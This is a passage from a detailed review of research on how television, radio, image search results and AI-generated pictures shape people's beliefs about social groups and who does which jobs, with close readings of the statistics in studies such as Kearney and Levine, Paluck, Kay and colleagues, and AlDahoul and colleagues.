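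Among boys, the same data showed a kind of mainstreaming. After heavy viewing, those who had thought there was little violence in the world thought there was more, and those who had thought there was a lot thought there was less. That analysis included only about 70 boys. Lasting influences that the team didn't measure could also confound the results from the whole panel. For example, a parent who thinks the streets are dangerous might keep a child indoors with the television on, and also make the child more fearful every year.

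### What a correlation of 0.1 can establish

With 406 samples, chance is not a plausible explanation for the average correlation. Heavy viewers do differ slightly from light viewers, but a fairly modest hidden cause could explain the difference. If a correlation of 0.07 remains after the usual controls, one unmeasured factor that correlated at 0.27 with both viewing and beliefs would be enough to produce all of it. Education's correlation with mistrust is about that strong, and the correlations for loneliness or poor health might be too.

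Measurement error makes the size of any effect harder to judge. People report their viewing inaccurately, and several of the attitude scales are unreliable, so the observed correlation is probably too low. For example, if viewing and beliefs were each measured with a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.107 would imply a true correlation of about 0.18. But researchers also measure income, education and neighbourhood imperfectly, so controlling for them removes only some of the confounding.

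Television's influence could also be larger than any of these correlations, because they only compare people who watch more with people who watch less. Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research* makes this argument for the defenders, noting that even light viewers have seen a great deal of television over their lives. If television had lowered every American's estimate of the share of women in law by 10 points, heavy and light viewers would still agree and the correlation would be zero, just as it would if television had no effect. To tell these two cases apart, researchers need people whom television reached later, or not at all, for reasons unrelated to their beliefs.

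## What happens when exposure to media is assigned or arrives by accident?

Television reached some places years before others, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with what the residents believed. Economists have used these differences in timing to study the effects of years of exposure, and a few researchers have assigned media, or visits from role models, at random. Most of these studies report effects, but they mostly measure births, attitudes and what students choose to study, rather than beliefs about society such as how many engineers are women.

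### Television that arrived at different times

Brazilian soap operas portrayed families much smaller than real Brazilian families. One network, Globo, produced nearly all of them, and its signal reached different parts of the country in different years. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) combined the dates of Globo's arrival with census data from 1970 to 1991. Women in areas with the signal had significantly fewer children. The effect was strongest among poorer women and among those in the middle and later childbearing years. The age pattern suggests that women stopped having children sooner rather than started later.

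In the version published in 2012, La Ferrara and colleagues found no sign that the result could be explained by Globo expanding first into places where families were already shrinking. Television could also reduce births in ways unrelated to the novelas, for example through advertising or by keeping couples up late. To test this, they looked at the content of the novelas and at the names parents gave their children, since a name taken from a novela shows that the parents were paying attention to it. Both kinds of evidence suggested that the novelas themselves reduced births.

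However, the census recorded births, not beliefs. A woman who watched novelas may have come to think that most Brazilian families were small, that other people approved of small families, or just that she would like one herself. The census data would look the same in all three cases.

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, came closer to measuring beliefs. They followed people in rural India for three years, while cable television reached some of their villages. After it arrived, people were less likely to say that domestic violence against women was acceptable, and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. Following the same people rules out fixed differences between villages as the explanation, but a village that gets cable may also be getting richer or better connected. Also, someone who has learned from television that other people disapprove of wife-beating might tell an interviewer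 that they disapprove too, without having changed their mind.

### A show that started everywhere at once

In June 2009 the American channel MTV launched *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about pregnant teenagers. It reached the whole country on the same day, so there were no areas without the show to use as a comparison. *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* (Kearney and Levine, 2015) instead compared places where many young people watched MTV with places where few did.

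They used MTV's ratings from the year before the show launched to predict how many young people would watch it in each of 205 local television markets. The show's own ratings could have skewed the comparison, because teenagers who were already worried about pregnancy might have been more likely to watch. Teenage births fell more in the markets with higher predicted viewing, by about 2.4% for each extra rating point (1% of the 12- to 24-year-olds in a market).

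In total, this implied that the show had reduced teenage births by 4.3% by the end of 2010, which Kearney and Levine estimated was 24% of the total decline. They also reported that the show increased Google searches and tweets about contraception and abortion.

The method depends on the assumption that, without the show, births would have changed at the same rate in markets where people watched a lot of MTV as in markets where they watched little. Economists call this assumption parallel trends.

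### What the reanalysis tested

Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, reproduced the original results exactly and then tested that assumption. Between 2005 and 2010, births fell by an average of 1.9% a year among white teenagers, 2.9% among Black teenagers and 6.3% among Hispanic teenagers. Markets that watched more MTV also had more Black residents, who made up 20.3% of the female population in the top quarter of markets and 7.6% in the bottom quarter. This gave the researchers reason to doubt the assumption, because births could have fallen faster in the high-MTV markets even without the show.

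So they reran the original model on the original years, but let the trend in each market's birth rate depend on its racial and ethnic make-up and its unemployment rate in 2005. The estimated effect of the show shrank to about a tenth of its size and was no longer statistically significant. When they allowed only for race and ethnicity, about a third of the effect remained, which was also not significant, while nearly all of it remained when they allowed only for unemployment. The margin of error stayed about the same, so a loss of precision doesn't explain why the effect disappeared.

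Jaeger and colleagues also ran placebo tests using false start dates for the show. Like the original analysis, each test used 18 quarters of data before the start date and 6 quarters from that date on, all from before the real launch. MTV viewing should therefore not have predicted a fall in births, but it did for 9 of the 11 false start dates at the lenient 10% significance level, and for 4 of them at the usual 5% level. With a false start date at the beginning of 2007, births appeared to fall by 2.2% per rating point, nearly the same as with the real date.

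This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 11 tests share most of their data, so they are far from 11 independent failures. Jaeger and colleagues also acknowledge that none of the results remains statistically significant after a strict correction for running many tests.

Finally, they added earlier years of data. The original data, which begin in 2005, showed no significant evidence that high-MTV and low-MTV markets were diverging before the show. Starting the data in 2003 produced significant evidence of divergence, and starting in 2001 made that evidence very strong (p < 0.001).

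The evidence from social media didn't hold up well either. In *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner found that the show's link with searches and tweets was insignificant or negative once they included periods without new episodes.

Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, had already replied to an earlier draft of the critique. They ran a placebo test within their own sample years, with a pretend launch in early 2008, and found no significant effect. They accept that the trends were not parallel in the mid-2000s, but argue that going back so far brings in many unrelated events. They call the choice of how far back to go "ultimately a judgment call". When they let each market follow its own curved trend, the effect stayed significant in three of four sample periods.

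That is a fair answer to the placebo tests and the longer data, but not to the test of racial composition, which came later and uses the same years as the original study. So the original estimate probably shouldn't count as evidence that the show reduced births. Jaeger and colleagues write at one point that the show had no meaningful effect, but the data don't establish that either. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they allow that the show may have had some effect.

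The show's effect is hard to isolate mainly because the show began everywhere at once, at the low point of a recession, when births were already falling at different rates in different groups. Jaeger and colleagues contrast this with the studies of Brazil and India, where television arrived in different places at different times, so a single national shock could less easily have produced the result.

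### A radio drama in Rwanda

Random assignment avoids the problem. Paluck's *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* describes a trial in Rwanda ten years after the 1994 genocide, which radio had helped to incite. The trial paired 12 communities by similarity and randomly assigned one in each pair to a new radio soap opera about reconciliation and the other to a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. Forty adults from each community took part, 480 in all.

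The reconciliation drama, *New Dawn*, is about two neighbouring communities whose quarrel over land turns violent. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace. Censorship kept the writers from mentioning Hutus and Tutsis, but the parallel was obvious. Once a month for a year, research assistants brought four 20-minute episodes and played them to the whole group, so someone who attended every session heard 16 hours. Between 35 and 40 people came each time.

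Afterward, the participants said how strongly they agreed with a list of statements. Paluck sorted these into personal beliefs, which *New Dawn* tried to teach directly, and social norms, which its characters acted out. The table shows the effect of *New Dawn* compared with the health drama. The unit, a probit, is one standard deviation on an assumed underlying scale of agreement, so it can be read much like Cohen's d.

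| Statement (reworded) | Paluck's category | Effect in probits | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence builds up gradually | belief | 0.04 | no |
| Marriage between groups brings peace | belief | −0.12 | no |
| People can recover from trauma | belief | −0.15 | yes, but opposite to the drama's message |
| There is mistrust in my community | norm | −0.10 | no |
| Trusting people is not naive | norm | 0.14 | yes |
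| People should talk about their trauma | norm | 0.22 | yes |
| My children may marry outside our group | norm | 0.28 | yes |
| People who disagree should speak up | norm | 0.29 | yes |

The effect on marriage means that a year of *New Dawn* would have lowered someone's chance of telling their children to marry within their own group from, say, 50% to about 40%. The larger effects are similar in size to the difference of about 0.2 between heavy and light television viewers, but the larger effects come from a randomised trial.

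Demand effects are also unlikely to explain the result. Participants who wanted to please the researchers would presumably have agreed more with the drama's explicit lessons, but their views on those lessons didn't change.

Behaviour may have changed as well. At the farewell party, the researchers gave each group a stereo and a set of cassettes and asked them to decide how to share them. Usually someone proposed handing them to the local authority. The researchers counted one dissenting opinion across the six communities that had heard the health drama and seven across the six that had heard *New Dawn*.

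This difference is significant in Paluck's test, but it rests on very few groups. Only four of the six pairs differed at all. *New Dawn* came out ahead in all four, but by chance alone the same side would come out ahead every time in one of eight such sets of four.

### Do perceived norms and personal attitudes move separately?

Paluck concludes that the drama changed what people saw as normal in their society but not their personal beliefs. If so, showing people what others do might reduce prejudiced behaviour more than arguing about what is true.

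However, most of the statements on which answers changed are not clearly about other people. "I advise my children" is about the respondent's own advice, and whether people should speak up could just as well be a personal opinion. Answers didn't change on the statement that most plainly describes other people, which is about mistrust in the community. From the questionnaire alone, it would be equally reasonable to say that views on how to behave changed while beliefs about causes and consequences did not.

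The group discussions support Paluck's interpretation better. In groups that had heard *New Dawn*, 27% of comments on why intermarriage brings peace described it as setting an example or a new norm, compared with 5.7% in the other groups. In the health groups, 11% of comments described intermarriage as a private choice, which nobody in the *New Dawn* groups said.

Asking people separately what they think and what they think others think is a cleaner test. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (2017), Tankard and Paluck asked the same Americans about both several times before and after the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. After the ruling, people saw Americans in general as more supportive of same-sex marriage than they had before, but their own attitudes had not changed.

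A court ruling has an authority that a television character lacks, and because everyone heard about it at once, the survey had no unexposed group. In an experiment Tankard and Paluck ran before the ruling, participants who expected a favourable decision also changed their own attitudes. So norms can change without attitudes changing, but sometimes both change.

Perceived norms may be easier to change than personal beliefs because people have less evidence about them. People know their own opinion of same-sex marriage but have to guess at the opinions of 300 million others, so they can learn something new from a visible event. Paluck gives a similar explanation for why some beliefs didn't change in Rwanda. The radio drama taught that violence builds up slowly, but the listeners had lived through the genocide and many remembered it as sudden, so a radio character was unlikely to persuade them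 otherwise.

By that reasoning, descriptive beliefs about jobs might be fairly easy to change. Few people have counted the women in a software company, so most have to rely on whatever examples come to mind.

### An hour with a woman scientist

A trial in French schools offers some support for this, since the students had probably met few working scientists. In *Do Female Role Models Reduce the Gender Gap in Science?*, Breda, Grenet and colleagues tested one-hour classroom visits by 56 women with a background in science. The trial covered 20,000 high school students in the Paris region, with classes randomly assigned to get a visit or not.

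In *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls Towards STEM?*, Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023) report that students visited by a female role model held fewer stereotyped views about jobs in science and about sex differences in ability. The visits changed students' beliefs, though some of the change could be a demand effect, in which students give the answers they think the researchers want.

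That can hardly explain what some of them went on to study, though. *Female Role Models* (Breda, Grenet and colleagues, 2019) reports that among girls in the final year of the science track, the share who entered a selective preparatory class in science or engineering rose from 11% to 14.5%. That is one extra girl for every 29 who had a visit, a large effect for a single hour, but the other 28 made the same choice they would have made without it.

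The visits had no discernible effect on the choices of final-year boys, or of pupils two years younger. The later paper adds that the girls whose choices changed were high achievers. They were about to apply and had the marks to get in, so a small influence could change their decision. The younger pupils, at fifteen, would not apply anywhere for years, so they had no immediate decision for the visits to change.

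Breda and colleagues also conclude that it isn't enough for the visitor to contradict a stereotype. How students identify with her matters too.

### What a generated picture of a stranger lacks

Listeners in Rwanda cried out when a character was beaten and clapped when the lovers reunited. They nicknamed pretty girls in the village after the heroine, and people accused of killing after the villain. Novelas also gave Brazilian viewers characters to follow from one episode to the next. A user who enters the prompt "scientist" and gets a picture of a woman at a laboratory bench sees a character without a name or a story, and has no reason to care what happens to her.

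The exposure is also much shorter, about 15 minutes in the experiments by Sim and colleagues compared with 16 hours in Rwanda. But the French visits lasted only an hour and still changed what some girls did, so long exposure can't always be necessary. Those students met a real scientist, which showed them that women do such work. Users who prompt a model for a picture of a scientist know that the image isn't evidence of this.

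People in Rwanda also listened together, and after an episode they spent on average 63% of their remaining time discussing it. Paluck suggests that listening together matters a great deal for norms, because someone who hears a character defend intermarriage also hears whether the neighbours cheer or grumble. A person who generates a picture is usually alone with it and so doesn't learn how others would react.

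None of these trials varied the story, the characters or the company of others, so they can't show how much each contributed. The health drama in the Rwandan comparison also had all three, so that comparison isolates only the effect of the message. A picture with none of these might still affect beliefs in a simpler way. Someone who sees fifty pictures of engineers, five of which show women, may come away with a rough impression of how common women engineers are.

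## Do skewed image search results change beliefs about who does a job?

Image search results are a good test of whether pictures of strangers can change beliefs, because someone who types "engineer" into Google Images sees dozens of people without names or stories. Since the mid-2010s, several teams have altered the mix of men and women in these results and then asked people what they thought about the job. People's answers changed, but by much more in some experiments than in others. The figure that later papers cite most, 7%, is easy to misread.

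### How skewed are the results?

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations in July 2013 and paid people to label the sex of anyone shown. They had to drop more than half of the occupations because, for example, searches for "dishwasher" mostly returned machines, too many hairdressers appeared with a client, and many firefighters were dark silhouettes. On the curve they fitted to the remaining 45, women would make up about 45% of the people pictured for a job with equal numbers of men and women.

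Some jobs had much larger gaps. Women made up 11% of the pictures of chief executives but 27% of American chief executives, according to *Who's a CEO?* (2015), the University of Washington's announcement of the study.

Later audits found similar average gaps. *An Image of Society* (Metaxa, Gan and colleagues, 2021) found that women made up 42% of the people pictured for a job that is half women, so little had changed since the first audit. It also found that people of colour made up 16% of those pictured for a job where they are 22% of workers. Pew Research Center (2018) analysed over 10,000 images for 105 common jobs. Men made up 60% of the people pictured and, according to the trade publication HR Dive, 54% of the workers.

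Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger audit in *Online images amplify gender bias*. Across 685 occupations they could match to US labour statistics, men made up about 57.5% of the faces on average, compared with 54% of the workers.

The audits disagree about whether Google image search exaggerates gender stereotypes. Kay and colleagues found that the pictures overstated the share of men in mostly male jobs and showed about the right share of women in mostly female jobs. However, their test for exaggeration fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). HR Dive reports that the pictures in Pew's audit were on average more gender-balanced than the real workforce, so Google must have made many jobs dominated by one gender look more balanced than they are.

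On average, then, Google underrepresents women by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points, well below the 18-point gap for software developers in Stable Diffusion XL's pictures. But as *Perceptions in Pixels* points out, most of this research uses queries that the researchers picked, so we know much less about what people see in their own searches.

### What does the 7% mean?

Kay and colleagues also tested whether the mix of pictures affects descriptive beliefs. They first asked participants what percentage of US workers in a job are women. To hide the purpose, they also asked how prestigious the job was, how much education it usually required and whether it was growing.

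Two weeks later, the researchers showed the same participants a page of search results for the same job, with a preset mix of men and women. Participants picked one picture for an imaginary business presentation, then answered the same four questions on the next page. The two-week wait was sensible because people who remember their first answers may repeat them.

The first estimates were already good. The real share of women in each job accounted for about 72% of the variation in them. To measure the influence of the pictures on the second estimates, Kay and colleagues fitted a regression. In percentages, it comes to

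second estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × first estimate + 0.07 × women's share of the pictures

The 7% is the weight on the pictures, so if women's share of the pictures rises by 10 percentage points, the second estimate rises by 0.7 points. For someone who first estimates that 30% of the people in a job are women, the formula predicts a second estimate of about 31.5% after a page of only men, 35% after a page with equal numbers, and 38.5% after a page of only women.

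Kay and colleagues write in their results section that the pictures determined about 7% of a person's later opinion, which is a reasonable description of a weight. But in their introduction, they write that the pictures had a small effect, "shifting estimations on average ~7%", and *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) repeats this version. Most readers would take it to mean that the average estimate moved by 7 percentage points, or by 7% of its starting value. The regression supports neither reading. Estimates would differ by 7 points only between people who saw a page of all men and people who saw a page of all women.

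Real search results are far less extreme. The share of women in Google's pictures of chief executives was 16 percentage points too low, so an accurate page would raise people's estimates of that share by about 1.1 points. For a job that is half women, where the pictures were 5 points off, an accurate page would change estimates by about a third of a point.

The weight has a standard error of 0.024, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.12. The true effect could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to nearly double it.

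The experiment also had no group that returned after two weeks and saw no pictures of workers, so we can't tell from the data whether the pages with few women lowered estimates or the pages with many women raised them. In the example above, even a page of only men leaves the estimate slightly higher than before. Pictures of men probably don't make people think there are more women. The rise more likely comes from random error in the guesses, because people who first guess very low or very high tend to give a less extreme answer the second time. This drift should be about the same whichever page people see, so the comparison between pages is still sound.

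### A larger effect for politicians

Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2024), in *Finding the white male*, asked a similar question about legislators and found a much larger effect. They recruited 304 Americans and 303 Britons and showed them a mock page of Google results for the lower house of their national legislature. One version had nine men for every woman, and the other had equal numbers. Participants estimated the percentage of women in the house before and after looking at the page for at least 20 seconds.

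The page with few women lowered estimates by about 11 percentage points in the United States and 12 in Britain, compared with the balanced page. Rohrbach and colleagues put the difference between the groups at 0.93 standard deviations, more than four times the difference between heavy and light television viewers. Women's share of the pictures differed by 40 points between the two pages, so each 10 points of that difference changed estimates by almost 3 points, about four times the effect that Kay and colleagues found.

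Neither page was accurate. Women hold 29% of the seats in the US House of Representatives, so for Americans the balanced page showed about 20 points too many women and the other page about 20 points too few. Yet across the two countries, the average guess was almost exactly right among people who saw the balanced page and about 11 points too low among those who saw the other page.

In this design, people may stick close to their first estimate. Rohrbach and colleagues dropped the question before the pictures in a second experiment, with 781 Americans, and the effect was about the same (11.5 points). They also varied race. A page with few non-white politicians lowered estimates of the non-white share of the House by 7.5 points, compared with a page balanced by both sex and race.

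The effect may be larger because people meet nurses and teachers in daily life but rarely meet members of Congress. People can also reasonably treat search results for a particular legislature as a sample of its members. And participants could probably guess the study's purpose more easily, since many of the questions were about women or minorities in politics.

### Feeling out of place

Metaxa and colleagues showed participants search results with different shares of women and people of colour, then measured their impressions of the occupation and whether they felt they would belong in it. Both shares affected the answers, and the effects depended on the participant's own sex and race, so an average over everyone could hide effects on particular groups, as in the television surveys. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Danaë Metaxa* (2021), Metaxa said that women and people of colour were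 more likely to feel alienated when the pictures under-represented people like them.

Skewed image results can make people feel unwelcome in a job without changing their beliefs about who does it. A woman who knows that 15% of engineers are women might feel unwelcome after seeing a page of men and still give the same estimate. That feeling could affect her choices. In the French classroom trial, the effect of a visit depended partly on how students identified with the scientist. But a sense of belonging right after seeing some pictures is weak evidence of what someone will decide to study.

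### Jobs that participants had never heard of

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, tested occupations that most Americans know nothing about: chandler (candle maker), draper (cloth seller), peruker (wig maker) and lapidary (gem cutter).

The mixes of men and women came from real Google Images searches for the word "person", which Vlasceanu and Amodio had run in the main language of each of 52 countries. About 90% of the people in the results were men in Hungary and Turkey, about 50% in Iceland and Finland, and about 30% in Belgium. Countries with more gender inequality tended to have more men in their results.

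In the first experiment, which the paper calls Study 3, 130 Americans said whether a man or a woman was more likely to work in each of the four jobs. They then saw a page of supposed search results for each job, with either 10% or 50% women, and answered again. They named a woman in 58% of answers after seeing pages with 50% women, and in 31% after seeing pages with 10% women.

Most of this difference came from the equal pages. The test statistics in the paper imply that before seeing pictures, participants named a woman about 39% of the time for jobs in the equal condition and about 36% for the others. The equal pages raised this percentage significantly, while the pages with 10% women had no significant effect (P = 0.32). Sim and colleagues found the same pattern in their first experiment.

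The 27-point difference isn't directly comparable to the 7% in the study by Kay and colleagues, because the two figures measure different things. Vlasceanu and Amodio asked people to choose between a man and a woman, which is closer to asking for a prototype than for an estimate of a share. Someone whose estimate of the share of perukers who are women rose from 45% to 55% should switch from "a man" to "a woman". People who don't know what a peruker is may well start out close to 50%, so a small change in belief could reverse their answer. Potter's objection to the two-option questions in television surveys applies here too.

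The participants also had almost no other information about the jobs. A page of image results for "peruker" may be the only evidence they ever see about who does that job, whereas most people already have some idea of who becomes a nurse.

### Choosing whom to hire

For each job, participants then saw pictures of two applicants, a man and a woman, and chose one. They chose the woman about 64% of the time after seeing pages with equal numbers of men and women, and about 39% of the time after pages with 10% women (figures again calculated from the test statistics). When they guessed who was more likely to get such a job, they named a woman about 56% and 27% of the time, respectively.

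These differences are large, but participants made their choices only after seeing the pages, so without a baseline the study can't establish which page changed their choices. The task was also far from real hiring, because the applicants were strangers in an unfamiliar trade and the decision had no consequences.

Vlasceanu and Amodio argue that the pictures changed people's prototypes, which then guided their hiring choices. In their statistical analysis, people's answers about who was more likely to do the job accounted for about two-thirds of the effect on hiring. However, the researchers randomly assigned the pictures, not the prototypes. Someone who has just said that a woman is more likely to be a peruker may pick the woman to be consistent, and the analysis can't distinguish this from a real change in how the person imagines perukers.

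Study 4 had 137 participants and replaced the pages showing equal numbers of women and men with pages showing 70% women. The new pages raised the share of answers naming a woman by about 32 percentage points. The pages showing 10% women lowered it by about 11 points, and the drop was significant this time (P = 0.005). Vlasceanu and Amodio describe the two shifts as symmetrical, although one is about three times as large as the other.

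The pages with 10% women had lowered the figure by only about 3 points in Study 3, but chance could easily explain the difference between the two results. Their average, weighted toward the more precise result, is a drop of about 6 points. So male-heavy pages probably have an effect, but a much smaller one than pages with many women.

Participants in Study 4 also more often expected a man to get the job after seeing pages of mostly men, and a woman after seeing pages of mostly women. Study 5, with 128 participants, replicated these results and also measured hiring choices. Participants chose the woman about 33 percentage points more often after pages of mostly women than after pages of mostly men.

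### Pictures compared with text

Guilbeault and colleagues left Google's results as they were and varied whether people searched for pictures or text. They expected pictures to have more influence because a writer can describe a doctor without mentioning the doctor's sex, while a photograph usually shows it. Guilbeault told Stanford Graduate School of Business that pictures "force the communicator to convey gender".

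Their audit supports the first part of this argument. They compared Google Images with text from Google News for 2,986 social categories, including occupations and roles such as "neighbour". For the text, they used a language model that places words with similar uses close together, and measured whether each category was closer to words such as "he" or "she". More categories leaned male in the pictures (62%) than in the text (56%).

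They also report that the average lean toward men was more than four times stronger in the pictures than in the text. That ratio is harder to interpret because the picture score comes from counting faces and the text score from distances between words. The raw text scores covered less than half of the scale, so the team stretched them to fill it. Other ways of rescaling the text scores gave similar results, but the two measures still have no natural unit in common.

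The experiment avoids this problem by asking people directly. The team recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans, 423 of whom completed one of three versions of the task. Some searched Google Images for 22 occupations and uploaded a picture of each. Others searched Google News and uploaded a written description of each. The control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they most associated with an occupation, on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

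Guilbeault and colleagues then looked at how far each rating was from zero, in either direction. The ratings of people who had searched for pictures were 0.06 further from zero than those of either the text group or the control group (P < 0.001 for both). The text and control groups differed by only 0.001. If we read the scale as a percentage, 0.06 is 3 points, such as the difference between 65% and 68% men. This is only a rough guide, since participants rated how much they associated a job with men or women, not what share of its workers are men.

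Ratings for some occupations differed much more between the groups. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group, a difference five times the average.

People who searched for text mostly found descriptions that didn't reveal anyone's sex, which could explain the whole effect. Among uploads that did reveal it, the ratings were still stronger with pictures (0.41) than with text (0.35). However, participants chose what to upload, so those who uploaded gendered text may have differed from those who uploaded gendered pictures.

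People also tend to favor the sex that is more common in a job when they choose pictures, as Kay and colleagues found when they asked participants to pick one for a business presentation. For a job that is 80% men, their fitted statistical model implies that the odds of being picked were nearly one and a half times as high for a picture of a man as for a comparable picture of a woman. If people choose generated pictures in the same way, the pictures they publish will be more skewed than the ones the AI model produces, at least for jobs where the AI model already follows the stereotype.

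The experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues can't show that the skew in Google's pictures caused the more strongly gendered ratings, because everyone who searched for pictures used the real Google, and nobody saw an accurate or balanced version. Accurate pictures of engineers would still show mostly men, and might strengthen the association between men and engineering just as much. The experiment is therefore better evidence about pictures as a medium than about representation gaps.

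The statistical tests may also make the result look more certain than it is. They compare averages for 54 occupations, but each participant rated many occupations, so a few people who tend to give extreme ratings could shift many averages at once. The team found similar results in an earlier experiment with nearly the same design, which gives the finding some support.

### Implicit associations after the search

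After the searches, participants took an IAT that measured whether they linked men with science and women with liberal arts. The table compares the groups' average scores.

| Comparison | Difference in IAT score | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures against control | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| Pictures against text | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Text against control | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Only the difference between the picture and control groups is statistically significant. The text group scored about halfway between them, so text may also strengthen implicit associations. The results don't establish whether pictures and text differ in their effect.

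Guilbeault and colleagues call the IAT results suggestive and treat the explicit ratings as their main finding, partly because the IAT scores were less consistent across their two experiments. When they retested participants three days later, the picture group still scored higher than the control group. Sim and colleagues found that stereotypic pictures didn't raise IAT scores, but they tested associations with brilliance rather than science.

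### How well do the experiments agree?

The next table compares the main results. It leaves out the experiment on belonging, which didn't measure beliefs about who does a job.

| Experiment | What differed | What participants judged | Difference in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | women's share of the pictures | percentage of women in a familiar job | 0.7 points for each 10 points in the pictures |
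| Rohrbach and colleagues | 50% or 10% women in the pictures | percentage of women in the legislature | about 2.8 points for each 10 points in the pictures |
| Vlasceanu and Amodio | 50% or 10% women in the pictures | whether a man or a woman is more likely to do an unfamiliar job | 27 points more answers naming a woman |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | picture searches or unrelated searches | gender they associate with an occupation | 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

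In all four studies, people's answers moved toward what the pictures showed. Demand effects may have inflated some of the differences, but they are less likely to explain Kay and colleagues' result, which came after a two-week gap and with distracting questions. It seems fairly safe to conclude that search results can change what people say about a job immediately after seeing them.

For familiar jobs, though, Google's actual results probably make little difference to people's estimates. The audits found average gaps of about 3 to 8 points. If each 10-point change in the pictures shifts estimates by 0.7 to 2.8 points, replacing a typical page with an accurate one would shift them by about 0.2 to 2.2 points. The larger shifts in these experiments came from pages much further from reality, or from jobs that people knew nothing about.

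The experiments also suggest that pictures affect people's beliefs more when they conflict with those beliefs. Participants in the study by Vlasceanu and Amodio already assumed that most perukers were men, so result pages showing men changed their answers only a little. Rohrbach's participants had a reasonable idea of how many women sit in the legislature, and a page with 10% women, far below the real share, lowered their estimates a lot. If so, results that exaggerate a stereotype will have little effect on people who already believe the exaggeration and more on people whose beliefs are accurate.

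Participants in all of these experiments also had reason to treat the pictures as evidence about the job, because search results, unlike generated pictures, mostly show real people.

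## Do AI-generated images of people change beliefs about who does a job?

In experiments, people who see AI-generated pictures of workers give answers closer to what the pictures show when asked directly about a job, even when they know that a model made the pictures. They could reasonably ignore a generated picture when estimating how many accountants are women, because unlike a photograph, it doesn't show that even one woman accountant exists. Tests of implicit associations give weaker and less consistent results.

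### Six pictures and a percentage

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* has the simplest design. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki recruited US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and showed each person six generated pictures. For each picture, participants recorded a few of the person's features, such as age, sex and race. They then estimated a percentage.

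Some participants saw pictures from the unmodified Stable Diffusion XL. Others saw pictures from versions that the researchers had modified to show more varied people. To vary sex and race, for example, the researchers trained twelve variants of the model, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, and used one at random for each picture. This raised women's share of the accountants pictured from 9% to 50%.

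| Participants estimated the share of | Ordinary pictures | More varied pictures |
|---|---|---|
| US chefs, dietitians or journalists who are White | six White people | one person from each of six racial groups |
| US accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors who are men | six men | three men and three women |
| Middle Eastern men who have beards | six men with beards | men with differing amounts of facial hair |
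| Middle Eastern women who wear head coverings | six women with their heads covered | three women with their heads covered and three without |

People who saw the more varied pictures gave lower estimates on all four questions than the 135 people per question who saw no pictures. The ordinary pictures raised estimates of how many workers are men, how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. But seeing six White faces had no significant effect on estimates of how many chefs, dietitians or journalists are White.

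The White faces may still have had a small effect. A comparison between two groups of 135 people has an 80% chance of detecting a Cohen's d of about 0.34, so it could easily miss a smaller effect.

The sizes of the other shifts are harder to determine because the paper plots the answers without listing averages, but the significance levels allow a rough estimate. On the question about men, the two groups that saw different pictures differed from each other and from the baseline, all at P < 0.0001. If each group had 135 people, that requires a d of at least 0.48 for each comparison. Since the all-male pictures raised estimates and the mixed pictures lowered them, the two groups that saw pictures must have been about one standard deviation apart, or more. Rohrbach and colleagues found a similar difference, 0.93, when they asked people about politicians after showing them a page of search results.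 On each of the other three questions, at least one of these comparisons was not significant.

An ordinary user would usually get all-male pictures. Someone who asks Stable Diffusion XL for six accountants has a 56% chance of getting only men, based on the share of men in 10,000 pictures of each job. The chance is 77% for mathematical scientists and 97% for tailors. The chance of getting six White people is lower, at 45% for dietitians, 26% for journalists and 5% for chefs. The sets about race also always included three women, although women make up only 0.2% of the chefs that the model depicts. Hardly any user would see six White chefs, three of them women, so the test with chefs is poor evidence about the model's real output.

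The task probably made the effects larger than they would be in ordinary use. Someone who has just recorded "male" six times can guess what the study is about, and has an obvious number in mind when then asked what percentage of accountants are men. Kay and colleagues hid the purpose of their search experiment and found a much smaller effect.

### Did the estimates become more accurate?

AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that the more varied pictures reduced people's biases, by which they mean that estimates went down. For example, people thought a smaller percentage of chefs were White. The researchers don't compare these estimates with official statistics, and a lower estimate can be less accurate.

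Roughly three-quarters of all workers in US labour statistics are White, but only one person in six was White in the more varied set. Suppose someone thinks 65% of journalists are White when the true figure is 75%. If the varied pictures lower that estimate to 55%, the error doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points. Seeing six White faces instead might have made the estimate more accurate.

The answer also depends on who counts as White. The official figure counts most Hispanic workers as White, but Latino people were a separate group in the pictures. Without Hispanic workers, the White share of the workforce is closer to 60%. Against that figure, the same drop from 65% to 55% would leave the person 5 points off both before and after. So we can't tell from the experiment whether people ended up with a better idea of who works as a journalist.

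The direction is clearer for accountants. Somewhat more than half of American accountants are women, so a set of three men and three women is much closer to the real mix than a set of six men. The mixed pictures therefore made people's estimates more accurate and the all-male pictures made them less accurate, unless people started with very low estimates of the share of men. The same is probably true of tailors. US statistics group them with dressmakers, and most people in that category are women.

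There is no good official figure for how common beards and head coverings are. "Middle Eastern women" includes women in Iran, where the law has long required them to cover their hair, and women in Lebanon, where many don't. Without a count, we can't tell whether pictures in which half the women cover their heads are closer to the truth than pictures in which all of them do.

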